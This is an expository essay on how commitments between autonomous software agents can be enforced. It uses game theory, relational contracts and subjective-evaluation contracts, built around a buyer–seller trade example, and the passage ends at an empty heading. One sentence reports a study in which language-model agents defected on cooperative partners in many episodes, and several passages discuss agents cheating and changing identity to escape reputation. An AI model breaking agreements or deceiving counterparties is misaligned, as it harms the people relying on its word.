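# Third-party and private enforcement of commitments among autonomous agents

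## What enforcing a commitment involves

A commitment is an undertaking to act in a stated way later, when acting otherwise may be more advantageous. Enforcement means either that someone detects a breach, judges it and attaches a consequence to it, or that something prevents the breach. Human traders rely on contracts, courts, reputation and repeat business for this. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular introduction to the work behind that year's economics prize, traces the difficulty of insurance and employment contracts to two conditions that occur together: the parties' interests conflict, and neither side can perfectly observe what the other does. If either condition were absent, the contract would be fairly easy to write. Both are present when software agents buy and sell on behalf of different owners.

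### A trade between two agents

Suppose that one software agent sells analyses of market data and another agent wants to buy one. They agree to swap a careful analysis for a payment, and each sends its side of the bargain before it can see what the other has sent. The seller can cheat by sending something thrown together in a few seconds. The buyer can cheat by sending no money. The payoffs are these:

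| | Buyer performs | Buyer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Seller performs | 2 each | seller 0, buyer 3 |
| Seller cheats | seller 3, buyer 0 | 1 each |

One way to get the numbers is to assume that each agent starts with 1, and that when an agent performs, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both agents cheat, they have in effect not traded, and each keeps its 1.

If the buyer pays, the seller gets 2 for an honest analysis and 3 for a bad one. If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller gets 0 for an honest analysis and 1 for a bad one. The seller therefore gains 1 by cheating whatever the buyer does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for the buyer. Both cheat and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each by keeping the agreement.

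Letting the agents talk beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to perform doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table. Even if the buyer fully believes the seller will perform, it earns 3 by not paying and 2 by paying.

A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium when no party could do better by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both agents to cheat. If both perform, either could gain 1 by cheating while the other still performs.

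Enforcement has to cancel that gain of 1. A penalty of slightly more than 1, charged for every breach and never for proper performance, would make performing the better choice in every cell. Mutual performance is worth 4 in total and mutual cheating 2, so enforcement that costs the pair more than 2 per trade leaves them worse off than no enforcement. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, raises the same worry about a powerful arbitrator system that checks whether AI systems mean what they promise. She thinks it is unclear whether the extra trade it makes possible would be worth more than the cost of running it.

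### Detecting, judging, imposing a consequence

For a seller to be "charged for every breach and never for proper performance," someone has to notice that the analysis is bad, and someone has to decide whether it is a breach or merely unlucky or not to the buyer's taste. If it is a breach, someone has to be able to make the seller worse off for it.

Different parties can do these jobs. Panther (1998), in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, a survey of how people punish one another without the law, begins by asking who decides on a sanction, how they decide, and who administers it, and notes that one party may decide on a sanction and another administer it. On an online marketplace, the buyer might detect the poor analysis, an arbitrator might judge the complaint, and the platform might withhold the seller's payment. Enforcement can fail at each handover. Even if the buyer spots every bad analysis, that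 doesn't help if the arbitrator can't tell good from bad. A correct ruling doesn't help either if the seller already has the money and nobody can get it back.

Prevention replaces the whole sequence. A vending machine doesn't have to pursue people who fail to pay, because it releases a can only after payment. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a similar approach for AI agents. The agent doing the work runs inside a sealed program, and each action it requests must come with a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. If the proof fails, the action doesn't run. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the program rejects the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating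 on record. The agent then requests a rating and receives a 5, which is below the minimum.

The case for prevention is strongest where a consequence would come too late. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that compensation cannot undo every harm, such as a passport sent to the wrong address. Their scheme still requires judgement, but before the act. No formula can settle whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an "expert" at signing, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. The program only checks that the verdict is on record, so it will enforce the verdict even if the expert judges hotels poorly.

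### Who can do the enforcing

These tasks can be done in four ways. The parties can watch each other and retaliate. The wider community of traders can refuse to deal with an agent they know has cheated. A third party can do the work, meaning someone outside the agreement who has no interest in which side wins. Or a program can carry out the terms. These methods are often combined. In the travel contract, for example, a program holds the family's payment of 300 euros, and an appointed expert rates the hotels.

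Writers classify enforcement differently. Panther, following the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, calls it second-party control when the victim of a breach punishes it, and third-party control when people whom the breach did not originally affect join in, so a crowd of traders who shun a cheat is a third party. *Self-help and the separation of powers* (Pozen, 2014) likewise uses "second-party enforcement" as another name for self-help. Legal writers often put the main boundary between the state and everyone else, so that "private enforcement" covers both a hired arbitrator and the parties' own reprisals. Panther's category of non-legal sanctions is similarly broad and can include an organisation with written rules and appointed enforcers, as long as the law gives those rules no status.

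In what follows, private enforcement means enforcement by the parties themselves. A hired arbitrator counts as a third party, and the traders' boycott is called community enforcement. The distinction is based on motive. A buyer that judges its own complaint gains from finding a breach, while an arbitrator should gain nothing either way. Whether the arbitrator is in fact neutral should be checked for courts as much as for private firms.

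Ellickson's scheme also includes first-party control, in which the person who breaks a rule suffers for it in their own conscience. The counterpart for an AI agent would be training that makes it inclined to keep its word. Such training helps when it works, but Ciliberto and colleagues object that it makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. Leskelä adds that an agent's attachment to its promises does not by itself make others believe them. In the trade example, the buyer can't rely on the seller's disposition when deciding whether to pay, because it has no way to check it.

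### Threats that a party would carry out

Private enforcement depends on threats, and a threat works only if the other side expects the victim to act on it. The trade example can be extended with a step after the exchange in which each agent can give up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 2. If both agents plan to perform and to retaliate if the other cheats, an agent that cheats instead gets 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 it gets by performing. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium.

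But the plans are stable only because the seller never tests the threat. If the seller did cheat, the buyer's payoff would be 0, and retaliating would lower it to −1 without improving the bad analysis. A buyer that cares only about its own payoff would not retaliate, and a seller that can work this out will cheat.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that survives this objection because every part of each party's plan is its best choice when the time comes to act, even in situations that would never arise if everyone followed their plans. If the costly reprisal is the only threat available, the only subgame perfect outcome is that both agents cheat and neither retaliates. A self-enforcing agreement, which each party prefers to keep at every point without outside compulsion, must be subgame perfect. According to Panther, the difficulty disappears when the punishing actions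 are themselves an equilibrium of the single round. The threat "I will cheat you next time" meets this condition in the trade example, since cheating is the best reply to cheating. But it works only if the parties will deal again, which is why repeated dealing matters so much to private enforcement.

How much future payoffs matter depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff one period ahead relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 today if it comes in the next round and 1.62 if it comes in the round after that. Impatience is one reason for δ to be below 1. Panther mentions another, the chance that a party drops out of the game before the next round. For a software agent, that chance may matter more than impatience. If its owner values next week's payoffs at 0.95 of today's but has a one in ten chance of replacing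 the agent before then, the effective δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

### What the parties see and what an outsider can establish

In the earlier example of the bad analysis, the buyer sees at once that the seller ignored half the data, and the seller knows it too. An arbitrator who opens the same file finds twelve pages of plausible charts, and would need to redo the work with the buyer's knowledge of its own market to tell whether they are any good. The quality of the analysis is observable, meaning both parties can see it, but not verifiable, meaning no outsider can establish it.

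Economists took up this distinction to explain why real contracts leave so much out. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) describes a research unit that tries to produce an innovation for a customer. Afterwards, both can see whether the innovation has any value, but no court can verify it. Tirole suggests this may be because the benefit is effort that the customer is spared, or because it is hard to separate from the customer's many other activities. The value of a market analysis is similarly hard to verify because it is spread across dozens of the buyer's later decisions.

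Whether the buyer paid is easy to verify from a payment record, but the quality of the analysis is not. An arbitrator that enforces only what it can verify will therefore make the buyer pay without holding the seller to honest work. The seller gets 2 for honest work and 3 for bad work, so it sends bad work, and the buyer ends with 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without an arbitrator. Even an honest enforcer can leave one party worse off than no enforcer if it can verify only half of the bargain, and a buyer that foresees this won't sign.

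Enforcement can fail in a similar way for a different reason, when the contract omits a term that later matters. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and needs pure coal for many years. The contract can't cover every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the important one, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of it. A laboratory could presumably measure the ash, but the contract doesn't mention it, so there is no breach for an outsider to verify.

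According to *Incomplete Contracts and the Courts*, most economic work on incomplete contracts has assumed a firm line between what is observable and what is verifiable, and critics have disputed the assumption. Tirole concedes a good deal to the critics, since a suitable procedure can often draw the truth out of parties who both know it, even when the judge can see nothing directly. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, finds that programs which execute terms automatically from a shared ledger can widen the range of workable contracts, because they improve what the parties observe and make verification cheaper. A contract can also replace an unverifiable term with a verifiable stand-in, as when "a good hotel" in the travel contract becomes "a recorded rating of 7 or more". The new term is enforceable, but it differs slightly from what the family wanted.

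### What changes when the parties are software

Most of this theory was developed for people and firms, which have a single body or registration, a lasting record of their past, and something to lose. Panther observes that a sanction is possible only if the punisher can make the wrongdoer worse off. Borrowing a term from the legal scholar David Charny, he says the wrongdoer must have posted a "bond" that somebody else can seize. It is far from obvious what bond a software agent has posted.

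An operator can retire an agent that has earned a bad reputation and bring it back under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies this choice between preserving a reputation and exploiting it, focusing on the controller behind the agent, who may suffer no lasting loss when an identity disappears. In the trade example, if strangers always perform when they meet a newcomer, an agent that cheats and then changes its name earns 3 per round, minus the cost of the new name, while an honest agent earns 2. Repeated cheating is therefore more profitable than honesty whenever a new name costs less than 1.

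Copying makes detection and judgement harder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes agents as temporary programs that an operator can fork, so thousands of structurally identical ones may be running with no dependable way to tell them apart. It may then be unclear which one broke an agreement, and shutting one down may do little to punish its operator if the rest keep running. But if the victim can tell which agents are copies, it can treat a breach by one as some evidence of how the others will behave. An agent that loses its memory when restarted between rounds can't retaliate against a cheat unless someone keeps the record for it.

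The law helps only indirectly. Agents are generally not legal persons, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, so a court cannot fine them, although the people or companies behind them may remain liable. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He is mainly discussing users and their own agents, but a trading partner has less access to an agent than its user does, so enforcement is at least as hard for the partner.

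Inspection is the one feature that might make enforcement easier. To see whether a promise is sincere, one agent could in principle examine another's code, or let a trusted outsider do so, which is impossible with a human trader. Leskelä cautions that present systems are produced by large-scale training and may be as opaque to one another as human brains are to other humans. She gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers have mapped but still mostly do not understand. Even an agent with readable code could have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection began.

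An agent may therefore be hard to punish even if it is easy to shut down, and its intentions may be unclear even when its code can be inspected. This raises the practical questions of when the parties' own monitoring is enough to make keeping an agreement the better choice, and what properties a neutral enforcer must have when it isn't.

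## Enforcement by the parties through repeated dealing

Two agents that trade every week can always punish each other by ceasing to cooperate. In Telser's (1980) *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, no outsider intervenes, and each party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, an overview of later work, adds that all enforcement is self-enforcement at some level, and that models leave out the incentives of third parties only for convenience.

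Software agents seem to need a reason to keep their commitments. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) found that language-model agents in a simulated catering contract defected on cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes, and kept doing so when the contract became easier to satisfy.

### When future trade outweighs the gain from cheating

Suppose that the seller and the buyer repeat the trade example every week with no fixed end, and that each follows the same rule: perform until somebody cheats, then cheat in every later week. Game theorists call such a rule a trigger strategy. If nobody cheats, each agent earns 2 a week, which is worth 2/(1−δ) today. A seller that cheats gets 3 this week and 1 in every week after that, worth 3 + δ/(1−δ). Performing is at least as good when

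2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In Telser's terms, an agent that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later week, and that loss is worth δ/(1−δ) today. At δ = 0.9, the loss is 9 and the gain is 1. But if an owner values a payoff next week at 0.95 of the same payoff this week, and has an even chance of scrapping its agent before then, δ is only 0.475 and the agent does better by cheating.

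The threat is credible because cheating is the best reply to cheating. It is also the harshest threat available, because an agent that cheats gets at least 1 whatever the other does. No other scheme can therefore sustain performance by both sides every week when δ is under 1/2.

The missing end date matters because if both agents know that week ten is the last, both will cheat that week, when no later trade is at stake. Nothing that happens in week nine can then affect week ten, so they cheat in week nine as well, and so on back to the start. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes the same collapse when a firm promises a bonus that no court can enforce. In the final period the firm has no reason to pay the bonus. The worker foresees this and makes no effort, so the firm offers no salary and the worker doesn't take the job.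 An uncertain end avoids the problem, because the chance of stopping after each round only lowers δ.

A more awkward objection is that a permanent stop hurts the victim as much as the cheat. After a breach, both agents would earn 2 a week instead of 1 if they resumed trading. If the seller expects the buyer to resume for that reason, the threat to stop won't deter a breach. Baker and colleagues note that game theorists disagree about how to handle such renegotiation, and they leave it out of their model.

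In the trade example, the agents can avoid this problem by making the cheat compensate the victim before normal trade resumes. For one week the cheat performs and the victim doesn't, so the cheat gets 0 and the victim gets 3. Then both go back to performing. Under this arrangement, a seller that cheats gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and then 2, so it gains nothing by cheating if 2δ is at least 1. The seller accepts the week of punishment on the same condition, because refusing earns it 1 that week but delays its return to 2 by a week. The threshold for δ is still 1/2, but the victim now earns 3 during the punishment and doesn't want to skip it. This only works if both agents know which of them cheated.

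### What a party can credibly promise to pay

Often one side works first and the other pays afterwards, at its own discretion. Economists call an agreement that rests on the parties' continuing relationship a relational contract. The central condition in Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, limits what such a contract can promise:

largest discretionary payment ≤ δ/(1−δ) × surplus per round.

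The surplus is what the parties earn together in the relationship, less what they would earn together without it. A party that withholds a payment saves the money today but loses its share of all future surplus. A promise to pay more than the whole future surplus is not credible, because the party can't lose more than that by breaking it.

In the trade example, cooperation raises the pair's joint earnings from 2 to 4, a surplus of 2 per round. Each agent would gain 1 by not performing, so their temptations total 2, and the condition again gives δ ≥ 1/2. The condition uses the joint surplus because the parties can move money between them. If the seller's temptation were 1.5 and the buyer's 0.5, an equal split would fail at δ = 1/2, but a fee that moved half a unit of surplus to the seller each round would make both willing to perform.

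Baker and colleagues work through a numerical example in which the firm keeps the whole surplus. A worker's contribution is either 0 or 1, and the firm promises a bonus whenever it is 1. A bonus of 1 would draw out the ideal amount of effort. The firm can credibly promise that bonus if its discount rate is 5% per period (δ ≈ 0.95). At 7%, the largest credible bonus is about 0.89, and at 10% (δ ≈ 0.91), no bonus is credible. The credible bonus falls so sharply because a smaller bonus draws less effort, which shrinks the surplus that makes the promise credible.

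Levin also finds that when effort is hidden, the best relational contract uses just two levels of pay. This makes sense if the money available is capped, since paying all of it for good results and none for bad ones creates the strongest incentive. When the worker's costs are hidden instead, the best contract may call for the same inefficient level of effort whether those costs are high or low that day.

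### Punishing when nobody has cheated

So far each agent has known whether the other performed. Suppose instead that both watch a single public signal, such as the result of an automated check. It reads "breach" with probability q = 0.1 when both perform and p = 0.6 when one cheats, but it doesn't identify the cheater. These probabilities and the results that follow from them are hypothetical.

Let the agents perform until the first bad signal and then cheat forever. Compared with mutual cheating, each round of cooperation is worth an extra 1 to each agent, and cooperation survives to the next round with probability 1−q. If W is the present value of all these extra gains, then W = 1 + δ(1−q)W, so

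W = 1/(1 − δ(1−q)).

An agent that cheats gains 1 now and raises the chance of a breakdown from q to p, which costs it δ(p−q)W. Performing is worthwhile if that cost is at least 1, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p − 2q).

With these error rates, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With a perfect signal (p = 1 and q = 0), it falls to 1/2. If false alarms are at least half as common as true alarms, no δ below 1 is enough, so even very patient agents cannot use this threat.

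At δ = 0.9 the threat deters cheating, but false alarms substantially reduce the agents' payoffs. The first false alarm occurs in round ten on average, and W is about 5.26, which gives an average payoff of 1.53 per round. Although neither agent cheats while the agreement lasts, this is much closer than one might expect to the payoff of 1 from mutual cheating.

Permanently ending cooperation after every bad signal is more punishment than the agents need. They could instead use a shared random number to end cooperation with probability 0.28 after each bad signal, which is the smallest probability that still deters cheating at δ = 0.9. Or they could cheat for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperating. This takes four rounds, since three are slightly too few.

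| Response to a bad signal | Average payoff per round at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Ignore it (so both cheat from the start) | 1 |
| Stop for good | 1.53 |
| Cheat for four rounds, then resume | 1.76 |
| Stop for good with probability 0.28 | 1.8 |

The highest payoff in the table equals 2 − q/(p−q). To deter cheating, the extra chance of punishment, p−q, must lower a cheat's expected payoff by 1. Honest agents face the same punishment with chance q, so they lose q/(p−q), or 0.2, per round on average. More patience doesn't reduce this loss, because although patient agents can break off less often, they lose more each time they do.

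*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents the classic model in which firms are punished even when none has cheated. The firms belong to a cartel and have agreed to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from overproduction or weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed time, then resume holding back.

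In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because otherwise overproducing would carry no risk in normal times and the agreement would break down. During the price war, no firm can do better by restricting its output alone, so no firm has to act against its own interest to carry out the punishment.

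On Green and Porter's account, sudden price wars may hold a cartel together, though economists had usually read them as a sign that it was breaking up. In their example, an industry that watches weekly prices and has a 2.5% chance each week of a false trigger would have about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, which they treat as presumptive evidence for the model, while conceding that its assumptions are restrictive. By the same reasoning, someone who finds two trading agents refusing to deal with each other can't infer that either of them cheated.

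The choice of which outcomes trigger punishment matters as much as the choice of punishment. Under the best scheme, the players either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one after each period. Pearce (1992), in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that a milder punishment would have to be triggered by a wider range of outcomes, which would make it harder to tell good behaviour from bad.

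In the trade example, suppose the agents replace their check with a stricter standard of proof that catches only one cheat in five but wrongly reports a breach only once in a hundred honest rounds. The formula now gives an average of 1.95 instead of 1.8, but the agents need to be more patient, because the threshold rises from 0.71 to about 0.85. If both are patient enough, they can do better with a check that misses most breaches than with one that catches most of them.

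### When the parties see different things

The firms in Green and Porter's model must all observe the same variable, because otherwise they couldn't keep track of whether they were supposed to be cooperating or fighting. Trading partners often have no such variable. The buyer judges the analysis, the seller judges whether the payment was correct, and neither knows what the other saw.

Suppose that each agent gets a private reading of the other's conduct, with the same error rates as before and independent errors, and that both plan to perform until they get a bad reading. If the buyer gets a bad reading after an honest round and trusts that the seller is following the plan, it knows that the reading is a mistake. It also knows there is a 90% chance that the seller's own reading was good and the seller noticed nothing. Retaliating would therefore give up a relationship that is very likely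 still intact. The buyer decided in the previous round that cheating wasn't worth that risk, and its situation has hardly changed, so a patient buyer will ignore the reading. But if the seller can predict that, it can cheat without consequence.

When agents have only private readings, the first to retaliate looks like the one that started the cheating. A public signal avoids this problem because both agents see it and know that the other has seen it. Each then expects the other to stop cooperating, so its best reply is to stop too.

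Cooperation is still possible in principle. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the trade example, this includes payoffs close to 2 each. Sugaya (2022) proved a folk theorem for private monitoring that doesn't require the players to talk to each other. It holds for almost all kinds of signal, provided that each player's signal can take enough different values. The ceiling of 1.8 doesn't contradict this, because it came from a yes-or-no signal that couldn't show who had cheated, so every punishment hurt both sides.

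The theorem is of limited help to someone designing a trading agent. It describes what happens as δ approaches 1, so it doesn't establish whether 0.9 is enough. It shows that suitable strategies exist, but the strategies in the proof are elaborate, and two agents built by different owners would have to arrive at matching ones. It also remains an equilibrium for both agents to always cheat. Turning the private signals into a public one is much simpler. In Green and Porter's example, a trade association circulates the weekly prices to its members. The association doesn't judge or punish anyone, but it gives all the firms the same number to react to. The agents could also report their readings to each other, but then each would need a reason to report truthfully.

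### Human traders with and without an enforcer

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) compared laboratory markets in which a third party enforced contracts with markets in which nobody did and traders had to rely on each other. Traders could make an offer to one partner or publicly to the whole market.

Without an enforcer, traders formed long relationships and punished low effort or poor quality by ending them. In the relationships that succeeded, partners shared the gains generously and delivered high quality from the start. The market came to resemble a set of separate pairs. With an enforcer, the long relationships and the sharing disappeared. Most trades were one-off deals that began with a public offer, and traders didn't care who their partner was.

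This fits Telser's comparison, since a partner that receives a generous share has something to lose if the relationship ends, unlike a partner on bare market terms. The islands also have a drawback, because a trader who stays with a trusted partner may pass up a better offer from a stranger.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to software. People in a laboratory know the session will end, so by the last-round argument, purely selfish traders should have cheated throughout. Many didn't, which suggests some cared about fairness or believed that others did. An agent built only to maximise its owner's profit may have no such motive. The threat to leave also depends on recognising a former partner, which is harder when an operator can bring the same agent back under another name.

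### How a better fallback weakens an agreement

In those experiments the enforcer covered the contract well enough that the traders no longer needed each other's goodwill. Baker and colleagues explain how an enforcer that covers only part of a bargain can do harm by undermining the parties' relationship without being able to replace it.

Their firm can tie pay to the worker's true contribution, which the firm and the worker can see but no court can verify. It can also tie pay to a measure that a court can verify but that tracks the contribution imperfectly. Sears, for example, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need. The firm would like to supplement the court-enforced pay with a discretionary bonus for true contribution, and the worker has to decide whether to believe the firm will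 pay it.

If the firm breaks its promise to pay a bonus, the worker won't trust its promises again but will still accept a court-enforced contract. The firm therefore loses only the difference between its profit with both the bonus and the contract and its profit with the contract alone. The better the verifiable measure, the smaller that difference, and the more tempting it is to withhold the bonus. According to the published version of 1994, sufficiently effective court-enforced contracts can rule out every relational contract, even ones that would otherwise have achieved the ideal result.

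Improving the verifiable measure can instead let the firm promise a larger bonus. This happens when the measure is so poor that a contract based on it alone would lose money, so a firm that breaks its word has to close down. A small improvement then makes the relationship more valuable without giving the firm a profitable alternative.

Baker and colleagues calculate where the boundary lies for a discount rate of 8%. They measure distortion as the day-to-day variance in the link between effort and the verifiable measure. If the variance is below about 0.92, no discretionary bonus is credible. Between 0.92 and about 3.17, a better measure reduces the bonus, and above 3.17 a better measure increases it. Their model doesn't vary the quality of the court, but a court that could verify more would have the same effect as a better measure, since the measure matters only because a court can act on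 it.

The same thing can happen in the trade example. Suppose an arbitrator arrives who can't judge a custom analysis but can enforce a swap of standard reports worth 1.5 to each agent. After a breach, the agents now switch to standard reports and earn 1.5 each instead of 1. Cheating still gains an agent 1 immediately but now loses it only 0.5 in each later round, so the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Agents with a δ of 0.4 could never sustain the custom trade, and the arbitrator raises their payoff from 1 to 1.5. Agents with a δ of 0.9 carry on as before. But agents with a δ of 0.6 used to earn 2 each and now earn only 1.5, because they can't trust each other any more. They might promise never to use the arbitrator, but after a breach both would want to break that promise.

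An arbitrator that made cheating less profitable would have the opposite effect. If it recovered half the gain from cheating on the custom analysis, and the agents still dropped to a payoff of 1 each after a breakdown, the threshold would fall to 1/3. Whether an enforcer supports or undermines the parties' own arrangement therefore depends on which it changes more, the gain from cheating or the payoff after a breakdown.

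The parties may not know each other's fallback. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal, such as an employer or a buyer, whose fallback is private information. If the principal sets the terms, it wants to understate its fallback so that its promises look credible, and then break them. If the other side sets the terms, the principal wants to overstate its fallback to get a better deal. In the trade example, a buyer with δ = 0.8 and no alternative would have good reason to keep paying. If it has secretly arranged another supplier worth 1.9 a round, it would need a δ of about 0.91 to keep paying, so it will cheat a seller that has correctly judged its patience but doesn't know about the other supplier.

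## When the counterparty is the judge

Many agreements let one party decide whether the other has performed. An employer decides whether the year's work has earned a bonus, a client runs the acceptance test on new software, and a supply contract may call for goods "satisfactory to the buyer". Often nobody else can judge. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, gives the example of an analyst who writes a report for his boss. Both can count the pages, but only the boss knows how useful she found it. A buyer of goods shipped across the Atlantic may be the only one who sees their condition on arrival.

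### The price of an honest verdict

Suppose the buyer of the market analysis now owes the seller a bonus if the analysis turns out good. Careful work costs the seller 1 and raises the chance of a good analysis from 0.5 to 0.9. If a good analysis is worth 5 more to the buyer than a bad one, careful work gives the buyer 2 more on average, as in the trade example, and the pair gains 1 after the seller's cost. Since careful work raises the chance of the bonus by 0.4, the bonus must be at least 1/(0.9−0.5) = 2.5 to make careful work worthwhile for the seller.

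The buyer owes a bonus of 2.5 if it calls the analysis good and nothing if it calls it bad. It already has the file, so in a one-off deal it will call every analysis bad. The seller foresees this and takes no care. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it also increases what the buyer saves by lying.

The buyer has a reason to tell the truth only if a bad report costs it as much as a good one, so it must pay 2.5 either way. The seller gets the money after a good report but not after a bad one, because otherwise careful work would earn nothing extra. After a bad report, the 2.5 must therefore go to neither of them. Economists call this money burning, even if the money goes to charity. Fuchs mentions baseball teams that fine their players and donate the fines.

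A careful seller still produces a bad analysis one time in ten, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 per deal, a quarter of what careful work is worth to the pair. The formula q/(p−q) from the previous section gives the same figure, where q = 0.1 is the probability that a careful seller gets a bad mark and p = 0.5 is the probability that a careless one does.

A neutral judge who could always tell good work from bad would make the burning unnecessary, since the buyer could safely keep its 2.5 after a bad verdict. Such a judge saves at most 0.25 per deal compared with burning, so one who charges more isn't worth hiring. If the parties can't burn money, the judge is worth up to the full gain of 1. Fuchs describes such a judge, a supervisor who is paid a fixed wage whatever ratings she gives. He adds that somebody has to pay her and that either side might try to bribe her.

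A buyer with two sellers doesn't need to burn money or hire a judge. It promises a prize of 5 to whichever seller does better, and draws lots if they tie. The buyer pays 5 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. Careful work costs a seller 1 and raises its chance of winning by 0.2, which is worth exactly 1. Fuchs warns that the sellers may collude or undermine each other's work, and that the buyer may collude with one of them. If the sellers are software agents, an operator that secretly ran both would collect the prize without doing any careful work.

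### MacLeod's result and the seller's own opinion

*Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) gives the general treatment of the problem. In its model, the buyer and the seller each form an opinion of the work that no outsider can check. Each then reports an opinion, true or not, and the contract fixes a payment for every pair of reports. Suppose the contract balances its budget, so the seller receives everything the buyer pays. Once the work is finished, each party can gain through its report only what the other loses. MacLeod concludes that the seller's pay can't reward effort under such a contract, and that for pay to reward effort, the buyer must sometimes pay more than the seller receives.

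Fining the buyer when the seller objects to a report as false doesn't work under a balanced budget. The seller would receive the fine, so it would object to honest reports as well, as Lang (2023) explains in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*.

The seller's report becomes useful once the seller no longer receives the fine. In the example so far, the buyer burns 2.5 after every bad report because nobody can contradict the report. Suppose instead that the buyer burns money only when it reports bad work and the seller reports good work. The seller still gets 2.5 after a good report from the buyer and nothing after a bad one, so its own report never changes its pay and it gains nothing by lying.

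If the two opinions match 80% of the time, a buyer that calls a good analysis bad has a 0.8 probability of being contradicted. Deterring that lie then requires burning 2.5/0.8, or about 3.13. When the buyer honestly reports bad work, the seller contradicts it only one time in five, so the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.2 × 3.13, or about 0.06 per deal.

| How often the two opinions match | Amount burnt after a contradiction | Expected loss per deal |
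|---|---|---|
| 50% (the seller is guessing) | 5 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 3.13 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 2.63 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 0 |

The correlation between the buyer's and seller's opinions therefore determines how much a neutral judge could add. If the seller can recognise its own bad work almost as well as the buyer can, a neutral judge could add little. MacLeod and Tan, in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation: the Effects of Timing, Malfeasance and Guile*, call the arrangement an authority contract when the buyer reports first. The seller's pay depends on the buyer's report, and the seller's information is used only to punish the buyer for lying.

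The scheme's weak point is that it leaves the seller indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the seller always says "good", the buyer loses least by saying "good" too. The seller then collects the bonus every time and has no reason to take care.

MacLeod claimed that in the best contract the seller's pay never depends on the seller's own report. Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, found that his proof is invalid and the claim is false in general. It holds when there are only two grades and the seller's opinion adds no information to the buyer's, as in the table above. When the seller is better informed, the best contract may reverse the roles, so that the buyer's payment depends only on the seller's report.

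Chen and colleagues also give an example in which no money has to leave the pair. The buyer pays 100 if the two reports match and nothing if they don't. At the agreed level of effort the two opinions are unrelated, so each party has an even chance of a match whatever it reports. A little more effort makes a match slightly more likely, which keeps the seller working. The arrangement is fragile because it puts 100 at stake to motivate effort with a marginal cost of 1, and because any positive correlation between the opinions at that effort level would mean some money has to be burned again.

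### Keeping the money from coming back

Burning money is difficult in practice because, after a bad report, both parties would rather split the 2.5 than see it disappear. If they split it equally, a bad report costs the buyer only 1.25, so the buyer will report bad work every time. The seller then gets 1.25 whether or not it takes care, so it takes no care.

Lang proposes replacing the burning with a gamble. After a bad report, the seller receives a random payment that costs the buyer as much on average as the bonus would have. A seller that dislikes risk values the gamble at less than its average, so it still prefers a good report, while a buyer indifferent to risk has no reason to lie. The contract should resolve the gamble as soon as the reports are in, because after that the winner will refuse to renegotiate. Lang suggests that stock options or an uncertain arbitration procedure could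 serve as the gamble. But this works only if the seller is more risk-averse than the buyer, and the operator of a software seller that completes thousands of small deals has little reason to fear any one gamble.

The contract can also adjust the quantity. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort (2026), in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, study a buyer that privately learns something about the seller's costs after the seller has reported them. When the buyer's report calls for a higher payment, the contract can also give the buyer a larger delivery, so that neither report leaves the buyer better off than the other. They find that this is usually cheaper than burning money, which becomes attractive mainly when the parties must fix the quantity before the buyer learns anything. Their seller hides its costs rather than its effort, so the result doesn't transfer directly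 to the analysis here. But it suggests that a seller of something divisible, such as a data feed, has options that the seller of a single finished report lacks.

### Dismissal, and reviewing several deals together

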